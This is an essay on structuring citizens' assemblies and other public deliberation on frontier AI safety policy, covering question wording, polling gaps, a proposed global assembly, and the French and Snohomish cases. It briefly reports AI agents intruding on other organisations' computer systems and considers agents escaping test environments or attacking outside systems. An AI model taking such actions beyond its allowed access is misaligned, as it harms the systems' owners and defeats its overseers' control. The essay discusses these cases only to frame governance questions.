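# How to structure public deliberation on AI safety policy so that it resists derailment

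## Public deliberation on AI safety and how it goes wrong

In public deliberation, ordinary people learn about an issue, discuss it together and then give their judgment to inform policy. Governments have used it for same-sex marriage, abortion, urban planning and climate change, and some governments, companies and campaigners now want it used for artificial intelligence.

Public deliberation appeals partly because many people distrust those who would otherwise decide. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from late September, 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another survey from the same week, in which 39% trusted neither major party to do a good job on AI. Campaigners have offered the public as the alternative. Citizens'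 Track on AI wants citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, and *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly on how fast the most capable systems should advance.

Public deliberation may not reveal what the public thinks. The outcome may reflect the influence of whoever wrote the question, the most confident participants or a well-organised campaign more than the public's views. Much of the skill in running these processes is in guarding against this.

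### Three formats

A citizens' assembly usually has 40 to 150 members, chosen by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members meet over several days, hear evidence, discuss it with the help of facilitators and write recommendations together. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit that promotes the format, notes that smaller versions are often called citizens' juries, panels or councils. It also cites a count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found 733 lottery-based deliberative processes between 1986 and October 2023. Ireland and France have held well-known assemblies, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal for assemblies on the use of personal data, lists Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen among the cities that have made them a permanent part of government.

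A deliberative poll is larger, usually with hundreds of participants, and shorter. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised it in 1988. According to Civic Tech Guide's *Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab*, organisers first poll a random sample, then send its members balanced briefing materials and invite them to spend a weekend discussing the issues. At the end, participants answer the same questionnaire again in private. The output is a measure of support for each proposal before and after the discussions, and participants don't have to endorse a common text. Researchers call both formats mini-publics because each is meant to be a small copy of the population.

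In an open consultation, a government or agency publishes a document or some questions, usually online, and anyone may reply until the deadline. Respondents need not read anything or meet anyone, and as a group they need not be representative of the country's population. Officials then sort and summarise the comments, which range from a single angry line to a company's legal brief. This is deliberation only in a loose sense, but governments use it for AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares calls for public comment on AI risk in Australia, Colombia and the United States.

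### What AI safety policy covers

AI safety policy here means rules meant to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The harm might come from people who misuse a system or from a system that acts against its operators' intentions. In the Quinnipiac survey of Americans, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

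The choices are no longer abstract. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of them law:

- The MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, to test models even before the companies use them internally. It would also let a federal testing centre impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".
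- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.

Some politicians would go further. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy was preparing to introduce an AI kill switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. These laws raise the further question of whether a federal law should override stronger state ones.

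A common objection to public deliberation on AI safety is that citizens lack the expertise. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in city streets and squares, proposes a division of labour in which residents decide on objectives and acceptable risks, and experts work within those limits. This is a good answer where experts broadly agree on the facts, but a weaker one for frontier AI, because specialists disagree about how large the risk is. A panel considering approval before release has to decide how much danger is tolerable. It also has to decide whose estimates of the danger to believe, which makes the supply of evidence unusually important on this topic.

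### Why an ordinary opinion poll is not enough

A poll is quick and cheap, and a good one has a more representative sample than any open consultation. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national US polls on the pace of AI, by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, the Associated Press with NORC at the University of Chicago, and The Economist with YouGov. Depending on the poll, 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI is moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

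| Pollster and 2026 dates | Sample and margin of error | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | The pace at which the use of AI is moving | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | What AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
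| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | What AI companies should do about "powerful AI systems" | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down until then 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | The pace at which AI technology is developing | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | The pace at which AI is advancing | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

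All five found a majority, so the general unease is real. The trouble starts when someone wants to know what to do about it.

CBS and Quinnipiac polls conducted about a week apart both asked adults what AI companies should do, with four options ranging from stopping to speeding up. In the CBS poll, 55% chose slowing down or stopping, compared with 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. Sampling error on a gap like this is a little over 4 points, so chance does not explain the 22-point difference. The obvious difference between the polls is that Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to the options for stopping and slowing down, which gives respondents a reason for restraint and suggests that it would be temporary. Support for stopping was 30% with those words and 12% without them. The firms and their methods also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a legislator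 cannot tell from these figures whether the public supports a halt.

The questions also measure different things. Someone may think that AI is advancing too quickly and still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps for fear of China. Among Republicans, 59% told The Economist and YouGov that AI is advancing too quickly, while 41% told CBS and YouGov that companies should slow down or stop. Campaigners on either side can therefore quote accurate figures. Even a single pollster can find majorities of very different sizes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News survey in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The following month, Fox offered "about the right pace" as a middle option, and 59% said "too quickly".

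Most of these questions don't require respondents to make a trade-off. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Promoting innovation also drew similar support from both parties. Respondents didn't have to choose which goal should come first when they conflict. One Quinnipiac question did include a trade-off, and 86% still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That is better evidence than support for a list of goals, but it doesn't show how much delay people would accept, or how much harm from the delay and to whom.

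Most people also have little reason to work this out on their own. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,502 registered voters in which half said that AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. Political scientists speak of "rational ignorance", meaning that one person's opinion has so little effect on policy that studying the subject is not worth the time. *Deliberative Polling®*, a flyer from Fishkin's group at Stanford, the Center for Deliberative Democracy, argues that conventional polls therefore pick up surface impressions of headlines. The group has its own method to promote, but its criticism looks fair on AI.

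Polls, too, can have sponsors with an interest in the result. The survey that Gold described was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Its figure of one half was lower than in any of the five polls above, so an interested sponsor does not always get the result it would like. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), US voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, but the institute is an advocacy group and chose those alternatives.

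Deliberation is useful because it gives people time, information and opponents to argue with before anyone records their opinion. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* recommends the method for issues on which the public knows little or has not confronted the trade-offs, and both are true of AI safety. But organisers can mishandle anything they add to an ordinary poll, and interested parties can manipulate it. For example, the selection of expert witnesses can be biased, and some participants can dominate the discussion.

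### Derailment and where it enters

A deliberative process derails when its result reflects something other than the participants' informed judgment on the question asked, whether or not the result is wise or welcome. Suppose an assembly is considering whether AI systems should need approval before release. It can reject the requirement without derailing if it has heard a fair case for it, but it has derailed if it endorses the requirement because nobody mentioned the drawbacks, even if the requirement is the right policy. Capture is derailment caused by an actor with a stake in the result, such as a company, a ministry or a campaign group.

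It can enter at six points, roughly in the order in which organisers reach them:

1. The question may favour an answer or leave out a live option. An assembly that must say how companies should test their models never gets to consider whether they should build them.
2. The choice of participants may fill the room with enthusiasts, or with people who resemble the population in age and sex but not in their views on AI. In open consultations the participants choose themselves, and many people never hear of the invitation. Aaronson and Moreno found that the three governments could have done more to publicise their calls and to give people the information they needed to reply.
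3. The evidence may come from one side, or may present a disputed estimate of the risk as settled.
4. The discussion may go to the confident and the talkative, while others hold back objections that would have changed minds.
5. The counting may turn the same answers into different results. From the CBS figures one can truthfully report that 55% want companies to slow down or stop, or that 87% chose something other than stopping. In consultations officials must also decide what a thousand copies of one letter are worth.
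6. The use of the result may undo everything before it, if the sponsor publishes the convenient recommendations and shelves the rest. In all three countries that Aaronson and Moreno studied, much of what citizens had to say got lost on the way from comment to policy.

Some of these failures come from within the group. Members accept a weak argument because nobody present knows the reply, or they go along with a majority to avoid unpleasantness. Like-minded people also tend to hold more extreme views after talking to one another, which is known as group polarization. Other failures come from outside, as when a sponsor picks the witnesses, a lobby floods a consultation, or somebody sends in comments from invented people. Good facilitation and private ballots help with group pressure, but not with a sponsor who controls the agenda. To prevent that, organisers need to separate the people who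 pay from the people who decide. The two kinds of failure also reinforce each other, because once a company gets a slanted briefing into the room, the participants will persuade one another without its help.

Nearly every powerful actor in AI safety has a stake in it. The companies have products to sell. On the other side, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups wrote to the Senate demanding binding standards, mandatory independent evaluation and no override of strong state laws. Governments have their own positions too. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix). Some of these actors may well be right, but they would still be poor choices to write the briefing alone. An organiser who agrees with one of them needs the safeguards at least as much as one who does not.

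The studies cited in *From Clicks to Consensus* suggest that mini-publics reason well, can overcome polarization and are not easily manipulated by elite framing. Most of this evidence, however, comes from carefully designed processes on subjects other than AI safety. A lottery by itself determines only who takes part. *The urban right to AI* is more guarded, concluding from cases of public participation that training for participants and explicit rules are necessary to avoid tokenism and co-optation.

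### Four tests

Since a derailed process can look orderly from the outside, judging one requires some tests of the result. Four will serve for every format.

Participants in a deliberation should be informed about the policy they are judging. Someone voting on outside evaluators, for example, should know roughly what evaluators can and cannot detect, what the drawbacks of a delay might be, and what the best argument against their own view is. Organisers can check part of this by asking factual questions before and after the deliberation.

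A person may want strict limits on the growth of AI capabilities and also want their country to stay ahead of every rival. They may have a way to reconcile these aims, or they may never have noticed the tension. Asking people to rank their aims, or to choose between them given a stated trade-off, helps show which is true.

One test of a deliberation is whether participants' new views last. If opinions return to where they started within a few months, the event may have produced little more than temporary agreement. But a serious AI incident after the event can also give people good reason to change their minds. A control group of comparable people who answer the same questionnaires without deliberating helps separate the effects of news from the effects of the event.

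Of the four tests, the hardest to measure is whether members' views were independent of interested parties, because nobody can rerun an assembly with the same members and a different sponsor. The usual evidence is indirect: who paid, who wrote the question, who chose the speakers and who could veto the final text. Independence still needs its own test, because members who received a one-sided briefing can be knowledgeable, consistent and settled in their opinions, and so pass the other three.

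## Setting the question and the promise to act on the answer

Before the lottery, whoever commissions a public deliberation has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. Either decision can derail the process.

### Which questions a lay group can settle

AI governance includes several jobs that call for different people. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four: setting values and acceptable risk, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. The essay is an argument rather than a study, but a real case shows that the division is useful. Hendrix recounts that during 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems.

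**Setting values and acceptable risk.** One question for an assembly is how many intrusions like these the public should accept in return for faster progress, and who should bear the damage. An engineer may can estimate how often an agent will escape from a test, but has no special authority on whether one escape a year is tolerable. Xiyue adds that an assembly's slowness does little harm here, because nobody has to wait for its answer before containing an incident.

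Because specialists disagree about how large the risk from frontier AI is, organisers should ask members for conditional judgments. Members could say what they would require of a company if a new system had a one in a hundred chance of causing a catastrophe, and what they would require if the chance were one in a million. That way members don't have to settle a dispute among experts, and their answers stay usable whichever estimate proves better. Most people have little feel for such small probabilities, so the briefing should compare them with familiar risks.

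To diagnose a technical incident, such as an agent leaving its test environment, someone has to read the logs, check the configuration and run the model again, probably within days. Xiyue would keep this work away from an assembly because an assembly is too slow and lacks the specialised knowledge, and because the details might be dangerous to share widely. Members could still follow an explanation of what went wrong. A Belgian citizens' panel on AI had a much broader exclusion, leaving out technical matters altogether.

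**Choosing an emergency response.** If an AI agent is attacking outside systems, a regulator can't wait three weekends to decide whether to shut it down. But a shutdown also harms people if hospitals or banks depend on the model, so officials shouldn't have unlimited discretion. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set the limits in advance. For example, it might let officials suspend a model for 14 days without a court order, provided they publish their reasons within a week.

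An assembly could review whether institutions acted properly, such as whether a company warned its victims promptly or a regulator used the powers it had. Judging conduct against agreed standards is close to what juries already do, and Xiyue thinks it suits an assembly as well as setting values does. Investigators would first have to establish the facts, and someone would need the power to make the company hand over documents. People who know that a decision ended badly tend to judge it harshly, so a fair review would also look at some risky decisions that happened to end well.

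So experts should estimate, diagnose and act, and the public should set the standards beforehand and judge afterwards whether anyone kept to them.

### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

The most ambitious current proposal would have an assembly set values for the whole world. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Eleven days later, Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued that agreement alone would not enable the companies to slow down, and that a global citizens' assembly could help.

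Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for lottery-based governance of AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Patel and Wilson (2025) noted in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a global assembly was already being set up, with climate as its first subject. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI has published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

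Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between the governments in Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials use "If we slow down, China wins" as their main argument against binding rules, so the race between countries serves as an excuse for the race between companies.

Landemore and Tang say that the AI race is a stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their posts. Any one of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others. The stag here is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing on alone. People often describe such races instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever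 the other does.

An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters so much. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4, racing while its rivals slow down at 3, racing along with everyone else at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks its rivals will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so slowing down is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds. That level of confidence is harder to reach with several rivals. A company that is 90% sure of each of four rivals, independently, is only 66% sure that all four will slow down, which is just below two-thirds, so it races.

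On this view, the companies would slow down without being forced if each had assurance that the others were doing so. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which is a start on verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and judge them against their own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. This is the appeal of an assembly that resembles humanity and is independent of both companies and states.

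The argument depends on whether the players prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice at any level of trust. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that the US government sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That should persuade a government that already thinks the danger is serious, but one that doesn't would still prefer to race even if it trusted its rivals to slow down.

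*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay Landemore published a month earlier about a broader consultation on what AI is for, gives the fullest answer to the question of who would obey the assembly. It compares the consultation's result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained weight over decades. States that refused to take part would lose diplomatic credibility and miss out on joint safety research and preferential deals for chips and computing power. Landemore admits that many of the declaration's signatories violate it daily, and decades are a long time to wait for a rule about pace. Someone would also have to impose the sanctions, and the countries with the most leverage over computing power are the ones whose restraint is in question.

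The members of an assembly could say what pace of AI development is tolerable, and later judge whether companies and governments had kept to it. They could not verify this themselves, because inspecting data centres and testing models is a job for specialists. Without the specialists' findings, the assembly would have no evidence to judge by.

Independence from the AI companies looks harder still. Landemore's August plan has three tiers. First, AI models would consult people worldwide and summarise their views, producing a draft within months. People would then deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a concluding global assembly convened by the United Nations. The first tier would run on the AI companies' own products, because only those reach enough people. Landemore acknowledges that the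 models' values are often more extreme than the average person's, in some cases more secular or individualist than any society's, and that the companies would still control the models. But a draft that began on the companies' platforms is a poor foundation for an assembly whose appeal is its independence from them.

Funding raises the same worry. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about lotteries and deliberation, such as Landemore's, have inspired AI companies to fund research on AI and democracy. Involving the UN would dilute the companies' influence, but the UN answers to states, and a lottery inside an authoritarian country probably needs the government's permission. At a minimum, a global assembly would need several years' funding paid in advance from many sources, a question that no company or government could veto, and a published list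 of the countries where officials had interfered with recruitment. Even then, the stag-hunt argument would work only if Washington and Beijing believed the assembly was independent.

### From "Should AI be paused?" to a question with options

Suppose a US Senate committee wants an assembly's advice on slowing AI down. "Should AI be paused?" is too vague a question, because two assembly members could both vote yes and want incompatible laws. It doesn't specify whether the pause would apply to chatbots already in use or only to future systems, or whether it would stop companies from training them or only from releasing them. It also doesn't specify how long the pause would last, who would end it or what people would give up.

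Adding detail to a question can make it worse. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. The question combines two policies with one attractive purpose, so someone who dislikes data centres but wants better AI cannot answer it accurately.

A better question would be, "Over the next two years, what limits, if any, should Congress place on companies developing AI systems more capable than today's best?" The committee would be the named decision-maker and would owe the members a reply. The members would start from four options.

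| Option | Main cost | Wording that favours it | Wording that hurts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new limits: companies decide what to build and release under existing law | If a company's own tests miss a danger, no regulator has to approve the release | "Protect innovation" | "Let AI companies police themselves" |
| Approval before release: companies may build a system but need federal permission to release it | Useful products arrive later, and the rule does not cover dangers inside the company before release | "A safety check" | "A government permit" |
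| Limit on growth: a federal body caps how fast capabilities may rise | Benefits arrive more slowly, and companies may game the measure of capability | "A speed limit" | "A cap on progress" |
| Twelve-month halt: no company may train a more capable system, and the halt ends unless Congress renews it | Benefits wait a year, and foreign rivals may catch up or pull ahead | "A temporary safety pause" | "Shutting down American AI" |

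The labels are the easiest thing to fix, but the main question can also be biased. "How can the country enjoy the benefits of AI safely?" assumes that development continues, while "How should Congress prevent an AI catastrophe?" makes the first option look negligent. In a question about limits, the words "if any" matter because without them a member who wants no limits has to object to the question before answering it.

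The range of options also affects the result, because people often avoid the ends of a scale. A limit on growth looks like a compromise when a halt is on the list, but becomes the extreme position if the organisers drop the halt. Adding an option to subsidise faster development could make having no limit look like the compromise. The best defence is to include the options that serious participants in the debate are proposing, and to let members add or amend options.

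A briefing has to present the same kind of harm for each option. If it includes the number of patients who would wait longer for new medicines under a halt, it should also include an estimate of the harm that might follow from having no limits. That estimate will be far more uncertain, but leaving it out for that reason amounts to setting the harm at zero.

Voting rules can also reverse the result. Suppose the first choice of 34% of members is no new limits, while 26% prefer approval before release, 22% a limit on growth and 18% a halt. The assembly has rejected new limits if the most popular option wins, but 66% want them if the organisers add up the other three. Neither summary helps a committee choose a particular law. Members should rank the options or vote on each pair, under a rule that the organisers publish before the first meeting.

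Organisers can test a draft question cheaply. They can show it to an AI company and to a group that campaigns for a halt, and ask each whether the question states its position in words it would accept. They can also run an ordinary survey in which a random half of respondents see one wording and the rest see another. With 1,000 people in each half, a gap of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be chance, and means that the wording affects the answers.

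All this assumes that the commissioner wants a fair question. Control of the agenda is valuable because it leaves few traces, since members can deliberate well on a question that somebody chose because it was harmless. *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, from DemocracyNext's newsletter, makes this criticism of consultations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which the companies set the agenda and key questions are often excluded. According to Landemore, Meta's forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024 covered matters such as chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivities and data retention. Those are reasonable subjects, but they don't address whether Meta should build more powerful systems.

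### What to promise, and the French example

A commissioner should promise a reply, in writing, before the first meeting. An elected government can't honestly promise to adopt whatever the members propose, as France discovered.

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron's government convened the Citizens' Convention for Climate, a group of 150 people chosen by lottery. The government asked them how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron said he would send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. In June 2020 the members delivered 149 proposals. Macron rejected three, including a 4% tax on large dividends and a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, and accepted the rest.

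The government and parliament filtered the convention's proposals afterwards. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. The convention also wanted a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kg, but the government initially set the threshold at 1,800 kg. A promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on the text.

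French ministers counted most of the convention's proposals as wholly or partly adopted, while Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted about a tenth as adopted unchanged. Both could have counted honestly, since a ban on flights at two and a half hours is a success only if partial adoption counts. At their last session, in early 2021, the members gave the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Macron had done more with the advice than most leaders do, but his promise made the response look like a betrayal.

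The convention is also an odd model for dividing work between citizens and experts. Xiyue cites it as an example of an assembly setting values, and the members did weigh fairness and acceptable burdens. But the government had already set the objective, and the citizens worked out the means, down to the weight of cars. That gave ministries many technical details to dispute. An AI assembly that wrote 149 rules for model testing would be open to the same disputes, whereas a few clear judgments on tolerable risk would be harder to weaken.

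A more useful promise would contain:

- the office that will reply, and the date, perhaps three months after it receives the recommendations;
- a separate answer to each recommendation: accepted as written, accepted with stated changes, refused, or passed to another body that has the power to act;
- a reason for every change and refusal, specific enough for members to dispute;
- for everything accepted, the law or budget that will carry it out and the date when it takes effect;
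- a meeting a year later at which members can question the commissioner about progress.

These categories would have settled most of the French argument about numbers. Ministers would have had to mark the flight ban "accepted with changes" and explain the changes.

The date of effect belongs on the list because legislators can postpone a law after passing it. In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed what KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) describes as the country's first comprehensive law on the use of AI in key decisions about people's lives, such as hiring, loans, insurance and school applications. Its sponsors wanted to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers disagreed about how to balance consumer protection with innovation and workability, and they postponed the law's start to June 2026.

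Governor Jared Polis then appointed a working group. In March 2026, nearly two years after the law passed and before it had applied to anyone, the group proposed rewriting it with a new framework covering what developers must tell their customers, what notice consumers must get and who is liable when something goes wrong. The Colorado Technology Association, an industry body, took part and voted for the framework on the basis of "targeted revisions". Polis called the agreement unanimous, but Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, said many of the yes votes came with caveats.

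Legislators wrote the act, not an assembly, though it later became the subject of a deliberative poll, and it concerns discrimination more than catastrophic risk. The revisions may well have improved it. But trade associations remain involved after an assembly's members have finished their last weekend and gone home. If a commissioner reports "accepted" when a bill passes and then stops reporting, the most technical stage is left to the people who can afford to attend it.

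### Snohomish County, 2026

The assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, is an example of an ordinary promise and an ordinary question. With more than 870,000 people, the county is the largest US jurisdiction to have held such an assembly. The subject was the county government's own use of AI, so we can learn little from it about frontier risks, but an assembly on those risks would face the same problems of agenda and follow-up.

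Two councilmembers, Republican Nate Nehring and Democrat Jared Mead, suggested the topic after journalists revealed how officials in nearby cities used ChatGPT. Nehring called it pressing but perhaps "less polarizing", according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The council approved the process by three votes to one. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran it with money from five foundations.

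The organisers selected 40 residents, and many accounts give that number as the size of the assembly. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions. The article was written in partnership with a company whose chief executive had briefed the assembly. Members received $500 each for about 40 hours over three weekends in May and June. They drafted more than 50 recommendations and approved 35 by anonymous vote.

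Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that each recommendation needed 80% support, so six of the 29 people voting could block it. A threshold like that gives the council confidence in the recommendations that pass, but it favours proposals that few people could oppose. For example, over 95% supported a recommendation that the county should "consider the current and future budget implications", which a council can accept without doing anything. Other recommendations are much easier to check, such as telling residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system, or having an employee manually verify any algorithm's decision that harms a resident. The members also wanted a human oversight board made up of experts, residents and county staff.

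The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider "how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient". This question favored using AI, because it assumed the county would do so and named only the benefits. One member, Hillary Moralez, told Sanford that she had hoped to "basically just stop everything" and had come to understand this was "completely not an option". The evidence may have changed her mind, but the question had ruled out her position before she heard any. A neutral version would have asked whether the county should use AI and, if so, for which tasks and under what conditions.

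Another member, Jessica Rhodes, said that organisers had been dismissive of environmental concerns and kept steering people back to the subject. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, answered that the assembly had to stay with the specific question the council wanted guidance on. She has a point, since a group that tries to discuss everything is unlikely to give useful advice. But the council itself evidently thought data centres were urgent, because less than three weeks after the assembly's last meeting it imposed an emergency moratorium of at least six months on building them (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The assembly had not proposed a ban, so the moratorium doesn't count as a response to its work.

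The council had agreed beforehand to receive the recommendations and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The local newspaper expected the council to say which proposals it would carry out, which it wouldn't, and why. Mead had said that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, and that it would be a disappointment "if we just look at these policy recommendations and file them away". Members presented their report on 8 July, and the council formally recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a public discussion with both councilmembers on 2 November, lists the assembly's achievements but mentions no recommendation that had become county law.

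Four months is not long for a county to write an ordinance, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. But without a published deadline, nobody can tell whether the county is still working on the ordinance or has quietly dropped it.

### Objections

Ian Shapiro, a political scientist at Yale, thinks that enthusiasts for deliberation misdiagnose what is wrong with democracy. In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (2017) he argues that politics works when parties compete over programmes and voters can punish them for the results. Deliberative institutions weaken that competition, and people with intense preferences and plenty of money can easily hijack them. Deliberation also takes time, and delay helps whoever benefits from the existing rules.

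This objection is strong for frontier AI, which can change a great deal in a year. A company that wants no regulation can delay it even if it loses the argument in an assembly, by persuading legislators to wait for the report, then for the reply, then for a working group on the reply. Snohomish County's council voted for its assembly in July 2025 and received the report in July 2026, even though the question was local and had no organised opponent.

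To prevent anyone from benefiting from delay, legislators should keep working on their bills while an assembly meets, and announce the date on which they will proceed with or without its advice. If they won't do that, Shapiro is right and they should skip the assembly. His alternative, party competition, also has gaps, because it helps voters only when the parties offer different programmes. Youngblood thought AI was a good topic for the Snohomish assembly partly because the major parties had not taken clear positions on it. This may change as Congress takes up rival bills, and an assembly could then help by showing voters what the choice involves.

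Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to giving mini-publics the power to decide, as happened in Snohomish, where about one resident in 30,000 had the final vote. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she points out that deliberation is supposed to change the participants' minds. They were chosen by lottery so that they would resemble the population, but if deliberation succeeds, they no longer think like the rest of it, and that is the resemblance that matters most. Everyone else didn't hear the evidence, didn't elect the members and can't remove them, so accepting their decision would, she argues, be blind deference.

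Lafont's argument seems right about binding power. A defender of binding panels might point out that people defer to juries and courts, but juries apply laws that others have made, and a panel setting the acceptable risk from frontier AI would in effect be making one. Her argument is much weaker against advisory panels, and she sees a place for mini-publics that challenge majority opinion or start a wider debate. An assembly on AI should therefore publish its reasons and its minority views, so that outsiders can judge the arguments, and an elected body should decide. A referendum can follow if the question is simple enough.

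Her objection is stronger against a global assembly, because no world legislature exists to take the final decision or answer for it. Landemore notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. That is a reason to begin with an imperfect process, but someone in Lagos or Ohio still needs a reason to accept its result before the flaws are corrected.

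Other critics complain that assemblies have too little power, and that companies and governments ask the public for its views, publicize the consultation, and then do what they had already planned. That can be worse than asking nobody, because it makes the public seem to have consented and uses up the energy of people who might have opposed the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* says that institutions treated many early efforts at public input on AI as "nice to have" and kept them apart from core governance.

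The companies' record supports the charge. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans. In some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard model. Yet in January 2026, according to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Anthropic's Claude models with input from the model and some outside experts, but not from the public. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, which funded 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants, and judges that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

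Lafont wants elected bodies to keep the power to decide, and these critics want the public's answer to count. A promise to reply with reasons by a set date partly satisfies both, since the commissioner must explain its decision but need not adopt the public's answer. The promise isn't legally enforceable in most places, and a commissioner that breaks it usually suffers only embarrassment. Organisers can reduce the risk by asking the commissioner, before they accept the work, what it would do differently for each possible answer. If it would do the same thing regardless, the organisers should decline.

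## Choosing participants by lottery

Organisers usually choose participants by lottery, which political theorists call sortition. The lottery has two stages because most people decline to take part. Organisers first invite a random sample of the population, then draw the members from those who accept. The people who accept are rarely typical, so organisers stratify the second draw, adjusting it so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education.

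### How many people say yes

Two assemblies on AI show how much a sample shrinks between the lottery and the meetings. The EPFL AI Center, based at a technical university in Lausanne, ran one in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and described it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, covers a national panel that met from February to April 2024.

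| Stage | Switzerland | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 7,000 | 16,200 |
| Questionnaires returned | 734 (10.5% of letters) | No separate questionnaire |
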